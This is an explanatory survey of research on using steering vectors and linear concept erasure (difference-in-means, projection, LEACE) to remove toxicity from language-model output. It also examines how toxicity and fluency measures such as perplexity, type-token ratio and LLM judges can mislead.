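# Whether steering vectors can remove a concept from language model output without degrading fluent generation

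## What does it mean to remove a concept with a steering vector?

A steering vector is a fixed direction in the space of numbers that make up a language model's internal state. Adding this direction to the state while the model writes, or removing it, changes the text, for example by making it warmer or less insulting. Steering requires no retraining, and switching it off restores the old behaviour. An obvious use is to remove a concept from the output. The usual test case is toxicity (insulting, hateful or profane text), because models learn it from the web pages they train on and few people who deploy a model want it.

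It is hard to tell whether a steering vector has removed a concept. A vector strong enough to stop a model from swearing may also stop it from writing sensible sentences, and a model that no longer swears may still represent abuse internally as it did before. Both problems arise from how the model gets from the prompt to the next word.

### From text to the next word

The models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a small model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and about 768 numbers per token. A token's list of numbers at any given layer of the network is called an activation. In this model, each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional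 space, which is why researchers talk about directions.

The activation then passes through a stack of layers. In the description by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each layer reads the running activation, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. They call this running total the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's stream to another's, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole thing as a sum, which in words is:

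new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h is the activation of one token. After the last layer, the model multiplies h by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token w with score s(w) the probability exp(s(w)) divided by the sum of exp(s(u)) over all tokens u. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a small shift at every step compounds over a paragraph.

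A steering vector is added to the residual stream between two layers. Because each layer only adds to this stream, the vector remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) contrasts steering with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and prompting, which changes its input. Steering changes the model's intermediate activations and leaves the weights and input as they are.

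The effect of a steering vector depends heavily on where it enters the model. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the model scores each word w by taking the dot product of its final state h with the word's own vector e(w). Subtracting αv from h just before this step lowers the score by α(v·e(w)), whatever the sentence is about. The result is a list of word penalties, and *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a learned vector at this stage acts much like a "soft" blacklist. If the vector enters earlier, the remaining layers compute with the shifted state, so the effect can depend on context. This makes steering more interesting than a word filter, but it also makes the side effects hard to predict.

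### Finding the direction and applying it

The standard recipe for the vector is called difference-in-means. Someone collects a set of toxic texts and a set of non-toxic ones, runs both through the model, records the activations at one chosen layer, and averages each set. Then:

v = (mean activation on toxic text) − (mean activation on non-toxic text)

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (October 2026) still gives this as the basic method, but reverses the sign, adding a vector that points from the unwanted behaviour to the wanted one. Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error on held-out examples.

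The research group EleutherAI has an argument for using v, the difference between the two averages, rather than the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. Nobody knows exactly which direction the model uses for toxicity, and human labels may capture it imperfectly. But any linear predictor that guesses the labels better than a constant must have a higher average score on the toxic set than on the non-toxic set, since otherwise (for the usual loss functions) a constant would do at least as well. Its weights therefore have a positive dot product with v, so moving along v raises its score and moving the opposite way lowers it. For any direction not parallel to v, some such predictor's score will move the wrong way. This makes difference-in-means the safe choice when the model's own direction is unknown. However, the argument doesn't limit what else the steering changes.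 If the toxic texts also happen to be shorter or more political than the others, v will partly reflect those differences too.

With v in hand there are two common things to do with it. Subtraction takes away a fixed amount:

h' = h − αv

where α is the steering strength. Projection takes away whatever amount is there:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The second formula works only if v has length one, so people rescale v first. The dot product h·v then measures how far the activation extends along v, and the formula sets that component to zero.

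A toy model with three numbers per activation shows the difference. Let v = (1,0,0), so that toxicity is the first number, and α = 3.

| State | Before | After subtraction | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly toxic | (2, 1, 2) | (−1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Nearly neutral | (0.5, 1, 2) | (−2.5, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |

Subtraction moves both states by three units. The toxic one ends up slightly past neutral, but the harmless one, which needed almost no correction, ends up far past it, at a value the model may seldom or never produce by itself. Lowering α to 0.5 brings the harmless state to zero but leaves the toxic one with three quarters of its toxicity. No single strength suits both, because subtraction shifts every state by the same amount, whereas projection adjusts the shift to each state.

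Projection also has a weakness, because it assumes that zero is neutral. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, point out that activations share a large offset from the origin. If harmless text averages 4 along v and toxic text averages 6, projection moves both to 0, which is typical of neither. The offset doesn't affect v itself, because subtracting one average from the other cancels it, but it causes this problem when the program projects the raw activation.

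Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, state the condition exactly. They look for the linear map, with a constant shift allowed, that removes all linear correlation between the activations and the concept while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Plain projection is that map when the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. Real activations fail the first condition, as just noted. In general, the best map measures each activation relative to the mean and corrects for the uneven spread. Part of the damage that people observe from projection may therefore come from using a formula that is optimal only in a special case, rather than from removing a direction.

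### RealToxicityPrompts and the early experiments

Moving along a direction is an older technique than large language models. Image generation researchers had long shifted faces along a "smile" direction. In 2017, researchers steered the sentiment of a model's generated text by fixing the value of a single unit, the "sentiment neuron".

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave toxicity research the common test it lacked, *RealToxicityPrompts*, which many later experiments use. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that treats a comment as toxic if it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They split each sentence in half and used the first half,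 about twelve tokens long on average, as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scores them.

The paper reports two main measures: the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the 88% only to 81%, which is good evidence that the classifier's toxicity scores depend on more than vocabulary. PPLM, a forerunner of steering that uses a classifier's gradients to adjust the model's internal states, lowered it to 49%. However, Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, because each took 14 seconds, compared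 with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, and 10 continuations give fewer chances of a toxic one than 25.

Toxicity scores from this dataset need careful interpretation. Han and colleagues report 0.527 for unsteered GPT-2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, using the worst-of-25 measure, while papers that score continuations without picking out the worst report figures near 0.13 for other unsteered models. The gap is mostly due to the different scoring methods. The classifier, Perspective API, is also unreliable. When three of the dataset's authors checked it by hand, their judgments agreed with it 88% of the time on human writing and 80% on GPT-2's. Earlier work had found that such tools overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service stops after December 31, 2026, so nobody will be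 able to use it after that to rescore old outputs or score new ones.

*Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021) was an early study of whether toxicity occupies a removable part of a model's representations. The researchers used BERT, a model that encodes sentences. They masked the offending words in each toxic sentence ("you're a complete idiot" became "you're a complete [MASK]"), encoded both versions, and took the difference. They then found the main directions of variation across thousands of these differences and projected seven of them out of the encodings of new sentences. Before this change, a toxicity classifier flagged 834 of 1,000 toxic comments from a news-comment dataset, and afterward it flagged none. On sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, the number flagged fell from 890 to 98.

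This is weaker evidence of removal than it appears, because Wang and colleagues trained the classifier before the projection and did not retrain it afterwards. On the news comments, it also stopped flagging the 300 harmless sentences that it had wrongly flagged before. The classifier would call everything harmless if toxicity had gone, but also if the projection had merely moved every sentence to the harmless side of a fixed threshold. The evidence that meaning survived is also thin, consisting mainly of a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.8 between the old and new representations. For a projection, the square of that number is the share of the vector's squared length that remains, so at 0.8 the seven directions had held a large share of it, 36%. Some of that may be the common offset, which BERT's activations also have. Wang and colleagues deliberately left generated text out of the study,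 arguing that decoding would muddy the result.

Two years later, the emphasis had shifted to generated text. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that two prompts are enough to make a usable vector. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one activation from the other, multiplied the result by a strength, and added it to the stream at a chosen layer while the model continued some other text. With this vector, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The continuation is fluent but doesn't fit the prompt, and it shows that the vector added love rather than only removing hostility.

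The first version of *Activation Addition* (2023) reported the best detoxification on record. With OPT, an open model from Meta, the method lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model, from 8.9 to 13.8. The revised version, which one author hosts under the original title, withdraws the record and acknowledges that the method "substantially increases perplexity". On a Llama 3 model, toxicity fell from 0.127 to 0.101, while perplexity rose from 16.0 to 20.4. On posts from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board, toxicity fell only from 0.323 to 0.305, and perplexity more than doubled, from 19.3 to 48.0. A rival method that combined the outputs of several models with a classifier reached a toxicity of 0.090 on RealToxicityPrompts with a perplexity of 16.1, almost the same as the unmodified model's,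 so reducing toxicity did not require the loss of fluency seen with the steering vector.

Jorgensen and colleagues built steering vectors without needing an opposite word. They averaged the activations on a dataset with the property they wanted and subtracted the average over general training text to cancel the offset common to both. They tested two vectors on GPT-2 Small by having it continue toxic comments. A vector from "loving" text gave the lowest toxicity of all the methods they compared, but also made the output markedly more positive. A vector from ordinary non-toxic comments lowered toxicity and left sentiment roughly unchanged. The second result is much closer to removing a concept, although the first would win if toxicity were the only score. They tuned each method to minimize toxicity and scored the results for toxicity and sentiment, but not fluency.

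### Three claims in one word

These experiments are all described as removal, but they support three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Suppression means that the concept is absent from the text, or at least rarer there. Erasure means that nobody can recover the concept from the activations. The third claim is that everything else about the model is unchanged, which Ostermann and colleagues call specificity, meaning a targeted change with little effect on unrelated behaviour.

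Subtracting a fixed vector may completely suppress a concept in a model's output, but it cannot erase the concept at the layer where the vector is subtracted. In the toy example, the two states were at 2 and 0.5 along v before steering, a distance of 1.5. After subtraction they are at −1 and −2.5, still 1.5 apart. In general, subtracting the same vector from every activation shifts both class averages equally. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations, can therefore separate toxic from non-toxic states as well as before once its threshold is adjusted.

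Projecting out the difference-in-means direction works better here because it makes the average activations with and without the concept equal. EleutherAI's researchers proved that neutralising this direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase a binary concept for every linear probe. A nonlinear probe might still find the concept, and so might the model's later, nonlinear layers, so any claim of erasure has to specify the class of probes it covers. Even if a probe at one layer fails to detect abuse, the model may still write something abusive, which can only be checked by reading its output.

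Specificity, meaning whether an edit changes only the target concept, is a separate question. Both operations in the toy example leave the second and third numbers unchanged, so the edit looks precise, but a model may not store each property in its own number. Suppose informality lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0). The toxic state (2, 1, 2) then has an informality of 2.0, and projecting out toxicity reduces it to 0.8, an unintended shift toward formal prose. How much real concepts overlap in this way depends partly on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions.

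In extreme cases, a model can score well on toxicity and still be useless. If it is steered so strongly that it prints only commas, a toxicity classifier would rate its output as non-toxic. A model with every activation set to zero would also score well, and no probe could detect toxicity in its activations.

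## How can we tell removal from broken text?

Real experiments also produce milder versions of the model that prints only commas. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) used several steering methods to make two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, less toxic. For one prompt, plain difference-in-means steering produced a dull but readable passage about a news article, which the toxicity classifier scored at 0.061. A more elaborate method, run with a badly chosen setting, produced "? of the. the. of the." and then a row of full stops. This text scored 0.002, which is about thirty times better by toxicity alone. On average, too, the bad setting left 36% less toxicity on Granite at a moderate strength than a good setting of the same method, although its text was more repetitive.

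A toxicity classifier responds to insults, threats and slurs, which meaningless text rarely contains. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists the usual forms of meaningless text, including repeated words, repeated punctuation and empty formatting, and warns that automated safety classifiers may count such text as successful steering.

### Two judgements for each text

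We can tell removal from broken text by judging separately whether each output is toxic and whether it is fluent, which puts it in one of four categories.

| | Fluent | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | Coexistence in the text: the model still writes well, and the concept is still there | Steering has failed on both counts, or the text was already a toxic loop |
| **Clean** | The goal | Suppression by collapse: the concept is gone because the sentences are gone |

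Removal and fluency have to be judged independently. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) used a large language model to grade outputs, with instructions to disregard relevance and coherence when grading toxicity. A string of commas should therefore get full marks for removal. That score is correct for toxicity and causes no problem as long as fluency is also graded.

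Here is an invented example in which a model continues 100 prompts, once before steering and once after.

| | Toxic and fluent | Clean and fluent | Clean and broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| After | 5 | 60 | 35 |

Steering cuts toxicity from 30% to 5%, but the number of usable texts, those both clean and fluent, falls from 65 to 60 because steering removes 25 toxic texts and adds 30 broken ones. Measuring toxicity only among fluent texts also hides this loss, since it excludes the broken texts. The toxic share still drops, from 32% (30 of 95) to 8% (5 of 65).

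### Why the totals are not enough

Even the full table doesn't show what happened to each prompt. At least two quite different histories fit it.

| Before → after | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic → still toxic | 5 | 5 |
| Toxic → clean and fluent | 0 | 25 |
| Toxic → broken | 25 | 0 |
| Clean and fluent → still clean and fluent | 60 | 35 |
| Clean and fluent → broken | 5 | 30 |
| Broken → still broken | 5 | 5 |

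In history A, the vector never turned a toxic text into a usable one. In history B, it repaired 25 of the 30 toxic texts but broke almost half of the harmless ones. An engineer could still use the vector in B, for instance by steering only when a detector finds toxicity, but in A this would not repair any toxic texts. We can only distinguish the two histories by comparing the outputs with and without steering for each prompt.

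Real data also contain changes in both directions. Makarov compared an input-dependent steering method with difference-in-means at the same strength, prompt by prompt. On Granite, the input-dependent method's toxicity score was lower than that of difference-in-means by more than 0.05 for 10.2% of prompts and higher by more than 0.05 for 7.0%. These differences largely cancel out, and the remainder is the method's average advantage.

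Pairing steered and unsteered continuations needs care, because a model that samples its words writes a different continuation each time, even without steering. Makarov avoided this by always taking the most probable token. But text written this way often gets stuck repeating a phrase, so some of the measured drop in toxicity may come from steering interrupting a repeated toxic phrase.

The "before" text also matters because it may already be bad. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) prints examples that an LLM judge scored from 0 to 2 for toxicity and fluency. For one threatening prompt, the continuation's toxicity score was 2.0 without steering and 0 with it, but its fluency score was 0.12 both times. Someone who saw only the steered text would blame the vector for incoherence that was already there without it.

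### What a toxicity score leaves out

Most studies now use an open classifier, an LLM judge or both. The classifier outputs the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) shows the difference with Detoxify, a popular open classifier. A continuation that used one swearword to complain that something wasn't live TV scored 0.9956. A death threat could score only slightly higher, so a vector that turned threats into mild swearing would barely lower the score.

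Another problem is that the steering vectors and the classifier can share training data. Makarov built the vectors from the Jigsaw collection of labelled comments, and the study's main classifier, Detoxify's toxic-bert, was also trained on Jigsaw comments, so the vectors may remove exactly what that classifier detects. Makarov therefore rescored the outputs with classifiers trained on other data. The best method still left less toxicity than difference-in-means, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the classifier. On Gemma at strength 3, the best method left 39% less toxicity when scored with toxic-bert, 21% less with a classifier trained on implicit hate speech, and 9% less with one trained on offensive tweets.

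### Perplexity

The standard check on fluency is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The minimum is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 1. Researchers usually compute perplexity with a separate model, since the steered model might assign high probability to its own odd text. Makarov used Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Macocco and colleagues used OLMo2-13B.

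An outside model doesn't solve the main problem, which is that loops are easy to predict. Suppose a 50-token text repeats the same five tokens ten times, and the outside model gives each of the first five a probability of 1/50 and each of the 45 repeated tokens a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is about 1.6, far better than that of a normal paragraph.

Macocco and colleagues give examples from a test in which they tried to make models write about carrots. The worst text, which went "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", had the best (lowest) perplexity, at 4.29. An ordinary sentence about London scored 14.41, and the short, grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31.

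The same thing happens with toxicity removal. With Makarov's bad setting on Gemma, raising the strength from 2 to 3 lowered the median perplexity from 7.0 to 6.5 while the text degenerated. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of steering as a text watermark, excludes settings that raise perplexity more than tenfold, but notes that this rule cannot catch repetition. Two scoring models showed the same pattern in that study, so the problem came from the text, not the choice of scorer.

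One fix is to reject suspiciously low values too. Saadatinia and colleagues accept a setting only if its perplexity is between 0.01 and 1.5 times the unsteered value. They chose these bounds using an LLM judge and their own reading. The lower bound looks much too low. Since perplexity is never below 1, this bound can exclude text only when the unsteered perplexity is above 100. The carrot loop, at about 0.3 times the perplexity of the London sentence, would easily pass.

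Some papers use "perplexity" for a different test, which measures how well the steered model predicts each next token of ordinary human text, often from Wikipedia. Loops can't produce a misleadingly good score here, because the model doesn't write anything. But for the same reason, the score is little guide to generation. The model always predicts from human text, so it never continues from its own mistakes, whereas in generation one strange word makes the next more likely.

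Results from the two versions are not interchangeable. When Makarov reran a published method on Gemma, steering raised perplexity by 3 to 17 times as much as the original paper had reported. The original paper measured perplexity on Wikipedia, while Makarov used human-written continuations from RealToxicityPrompts, which may explain part of the gap. Low perplexity also does not guarantee that a model's predictions are correct. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a transformer of the kind they study predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the same model gets wrong. The proof does not estimate how common such sequences are.

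### Counting words and checking relevance

The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. One steered model in the carrot test repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Two rounds of that sentence contain 20 words but only 6 different ones, so the ratio is 0.3. Makarov used a similar measure, distinct-4, which is the share of four-word sequences in a text that are different from one another. As the bad setting on Gemma went from strength 2 to 3, distinct-4 fell from 0.79 to 0.53, reflecting the collapse in the text, while perplexity gave the collapsed text a better score.

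Both measures detect little besides repetition. Shuffling the words of a good sentence turns it into nonsense but doesn't change its type-token ratio. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" repeat, so comparisons are only fair between texts of similar length.

A text can also be fluent and have nothing to do with the prompt. As a quick check, Macocco and colleagues turn the prompt and the continuation into vectors with Sentence-BERT, a model that represents sentences by their meaning, and take the cosine similarity. But a good answer need not resemble the question. A dictionary-style definition of sound scored 0.66 for "Describe a sound", while an actual story written for "Narrate a journey" scored 0.33. If a prompt is abusive, a continuation may be similar to it partly because both are abusive, so successfully removing toxicity could lower the score.

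### Asking another model

An LLM judge rates only what its instructions ask it to rate, though in principle it could catch everything that the formulas miss. Macocco and colleagues tell the judge to ignore relevance when it rates fluency, so fluent text about the wrong subject gets full marks. Saadatinia and colleagues give a similar example, with a prompt about a commentator named Beck explaining rights to "idiots". The steered continuation praised Beck as "a proponent of hubris reduction" and went on to the authority of the Lisbon Treaty, yet the judge's fluency score rose from 1.20 to 1.70. A third rating, for relevance, would catch this, but Macocco and colleagues found that their judge's safety training often kept it from rating relevance when the prompts were toxic.

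Dropping texts before judging can also hide broken output. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four instruction-tuned models on traits such as flattery and refusal, and had a judge compare responses to the same prompts under negative, zero and positive steering. In 12 of the 288 comparison sets, at least one response was still running after 4,096 tokens, and Raj reports dropping those sets before judging. Failure to stop is one of the clearest signs of broken generation, so the exclusion makes the judged sample look less broken than the full one.

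Multiple-choice benchmarks, the best known of which is MMLU, a large set of exam questions, are the weakest evidence about fluency. The model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, which it can do without being able to finish a sentence. Papers still often use MMLU and perplexity together to check quality. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026), which tests toxicity suppression among other things, does this. The runaway responses in Raj's experiment occurred even though the settings were chosen to protect scores on MMLU and two similar benchmarks.

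### Testing the measures themselves

Macocco and colleagues provide the best evidence on which of these measures to trust. They took four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version. They ran all eight versions without intervention, with a prompt, with fine-tuning and with three kinds of steering. For each of the 48 combinations, they compared average scores from the LLM judge with averages of the measures that take less compute.

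The researchers first checked the judge against human ratings. They rated about 1,200 texts for fluency and 200 for toxicity on the judge's 0-to-2 scale, without knowing where each text came from. Agreement between human and judge, measured by kappa (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.856 for toxicity and 0.620 for fluency. Yet human and judge gave identical scores about equally often, to 86% of the texts for toxicity and about 85% for fluency. Kappa is lower for fluency because those scores bunch together more, which makes agreement by chance more likely, and kappa corrects for chance. The judge's fluency score is therefore usable, but less reliable than its toxicity score.

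The researchers then used rank correlation to compare the judge with measures that need little compute. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the combinations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. An ordinary toxicity classifier ranked the combinations almost as the judge did, with a correlation of 0.96. For fluency, the correlation with the judge was 0.81 for the type-token ratio and 0 for perplexity, the standard measure in the field.

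The zero correlation mixes two opposite effects because it pools very different methods. Looping texts from steered models had low perplexity and poor fluency, while fine-tuned models wrote phrases that are fluent but hard to predict, such as "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Within a sweep of one steering method, rising perplexity may still be a fair warning before any looping starts. The correlations are also between averages over many texts, so they show whether a measure can rank methods, but not whether it can spot a single broken output.

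A bigger reservation is that all the fluency correlations, and the human check on fluency, come from experiments that added concepts. Adding "carrot" too strongly makes a model repeat "carrot", so a measure of repetition is bound to do well. When the aim is to remove toxicity, there is no such word to repeat, and the text could fail in other ways, such as wandering off topic or becoming vague. The researchers left the toxicity outputs out of their overall comparison of easily computed fluency measures because those prompts tend to make the text monotonous and unnatural on their own. Applying the 0.81 figure to removal is therefore an extrapolation. Makarov's results give it some support, since a collapse during detoxification showed up in distinct-4 but not in perplexity, but that was one failure with one badly chosen setting.

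### Comparing methods fairly

Even with good enough measures, comparing two steering methods at a single strength each can mislead. Strength is a multiplier, and a value of 3 in one method may not be equivalent to a value of 3 in another. A method may seem to do little damage to fluency only because it was applied weakly.

One can separate removal from damage to the text by running each method over a range of strengths, plotting toxicity against quality, and comparing the curves at equal toxicity. On Granite, with both methods at strength 3, Makarov's best method had a median perplexity 17% higher than difference-in-means, so it seemed to damage the text more, but it also left 61% less toxicity. Difference-in-means needed a strength of about 4.4 to get toxicity that low, and compared with that setting, Makarov's method at strength 3 had 12.5% lower perplexity. *GAPS* (2026), which tests steering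 that switches on only in some contexts, also compares perplexity and MMLU at matched toxicity.

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses a variant that finds the steering strength giving a fixed fraction of the largest effect in a run, such as half, and compares the loss of accuracy at that strength. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing the same kind of steering in full-precision and compressed models. It would be a less fair way to compare rival detoxification methods, because a method with a smaller maximum effect would be tested at a smaller effect.

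One can also compare how much each method removes at matched quality. Raj sets a limit on quality loss, such as three percentage points on any of three benchmarks, and picks the strength with the largest effect within that limit. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) keeps only settings whose coherence, rated from 1 to 5 by an LLM judge, averages above 2.5. This filter is loose, because a setting where 60% of passages scored 1 and the rest scored 5 would pass with an average of 2.6.

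The best strength in a sweep should be tested again on fresh data, because it may have come out ahead partly by luck. When Raj did this and allowed benchmark scores to fall by at most one percentage point, only 9 of 24 chosen settings kept both their effect and their benchmark scores on new questions. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 did. Some of the failures at the one-point limit may be due to the strict statistical test rather than real damage.

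None of this helps if the quality axis is wrong. A method that produces loops can have low toxicity and low perplexity, which puts it in the best corner of a plot of the two. It is safer to plot the number of texts that are both clean and fluent against steering strength. In the invented example, that number is 65 with no steering and 60 at the strength shown, so steering at that strength is worse than leaving the model alone. We would need the rest of the sweep to know whether a weaker setting gets above 65.

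## Can a concept direction be separated from everything else the model represents?

Testing many steering strengths may turn up one that gives clean and fluent text, but it doesn't explain why such a strength should exist. The theory behind steering starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which in its popular form holds that a neural network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. Removing toxicity without harming fluency would require toxicity to have one direction that works in every context and overlaps very little with the directions for grammar, topic and register (how formal the text is).

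### One direction per concept

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, since GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, and success with one concept in one model is weak evidence about other concepts or models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

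Toxicity therefore needs its own evidence. Lee and colleagues list detoxification among the supporting cases because Turner, Thiergart and colleagues lowered toxicity somewhat with a steering vector. That seems generous, since a vector can do this without toxicity having a direction of its own.

The answer can also depend on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used linear probes to read the state of the board from a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that had to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes that had to tell "my" pieces from "yours" were right 99% of the time. The model represented the board linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by their color. Similarly, the definition of toxicity used by Perspective API or a group of annotators may not match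 a model's internal categories well.

Overlap between directions is a separate problem. A space with 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that, which researchers call superposition, some of the directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain that reading one feature then also picks up others that are active at the same time. A model can still use its features despite this overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each feature has a direction and a linear readout.

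Overlap still affects editing, because subtracting αv from an activation changes its component along any other direction w by α(v·w), where v and w have length one. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, v·w is typically about 0.036 in magnitude, so the edit barely changes any single unrelated feature. But if a model stored 10,000 features in random directions, the squared changes would add up to about 13α², compared with α² along v itself. Real directions aren't random, and toxicity presumably overlaps more with anger than with verb tense. Even if two concept vectors are nearly at right angles, that is weak evidence that they are separate, because, as Lee and colleagues note, random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles too.

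### Removing a concept by repeated projection

Even if a concept has no single direction, it may leave a trace that linear probes can find. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a way to remove the whole linear trace, called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project out the direction that the classifier uses, which makes its output the same for every vector.
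3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project out its direction as well.
4. Repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) tests whether gender can be removed from GloVe word vectors. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes the direction it uses. Before any removal, a linear classifier could tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones every time. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy was 49.3%, about chance, but a neural network with a single hidden layer still got 85.0% right.

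In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out only the difference between the two class averages. This single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and it disturbed the similarities between other words less. Projecting out a classifier's direction removes only the part of the difference that lies along that direction. Unless the classifier points exactly along the difference, some of it remains for the next classifier to use. This suggests a simpler explanation for the many rounds than the one Ravfogel and colleagues gave, which was that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

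### LEACE, the smallest linear edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved the EleutherAI result mentioned earlier in *LEACE*, showing that linear probes can learn nothing about a concept exactly when the class averages are equal. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the usual convex loss functions, replacing each activation with its class average never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gives the same output every time, so its original loss can't be lower than that of a constant. An equivalent condition is that every number in the activation has zero covariance with the concept label.

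Many edits meet this condition. LEACE is the one among all linear maps, with a constant shift allowed, that changes the activations least in average squared distance:

h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a concept with only two values, such as toxic and non-toxic, the formula simplifies to

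h' = h − a(h)v, where a(h) = v·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (v·Σ⁻¹v)

where v is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, assumed to be invertible. LEACE therefore moves each activation along the ordinary steering vector, but decides how far with a reading that corrects for correlations between directions. Plain projection is a special case of this formula, as Gaintseva and colleagues showed.

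Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, but the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, was far more damaging. The same researchers did this at every layer of several language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B's error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions. Pythia 12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from ignoring context and predicting each token by its overall frequency. At some layers LEACE also made the activations grow until the computation failed, so the researchers had to blend it with plain projection.

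Even the smallest possible linear edit can therefore ruin a model if fluent writing depends on the concept. Removing toxicity should do less damage, since grammar doesn't depend on slurs. But Belrose and colleagues did not test this, and they called for experiments on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

### What a probe can still find

LEACE's guarantee has limits even for linear readings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the two groups correctly when their averages are equal. Suppose every toxic text scores 0 along some direction, while 90% of harmless texts score −1 and the other 10% score +9. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove along this direction. Yet a cutoff at −0.5 correctly sorts all the toxic texts and 90% of the harmless ones. Training with a convex loss would miss this cutoff, but a model's own layers contain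 many units that respond only above some threshold, and these could apply such a cutoff.

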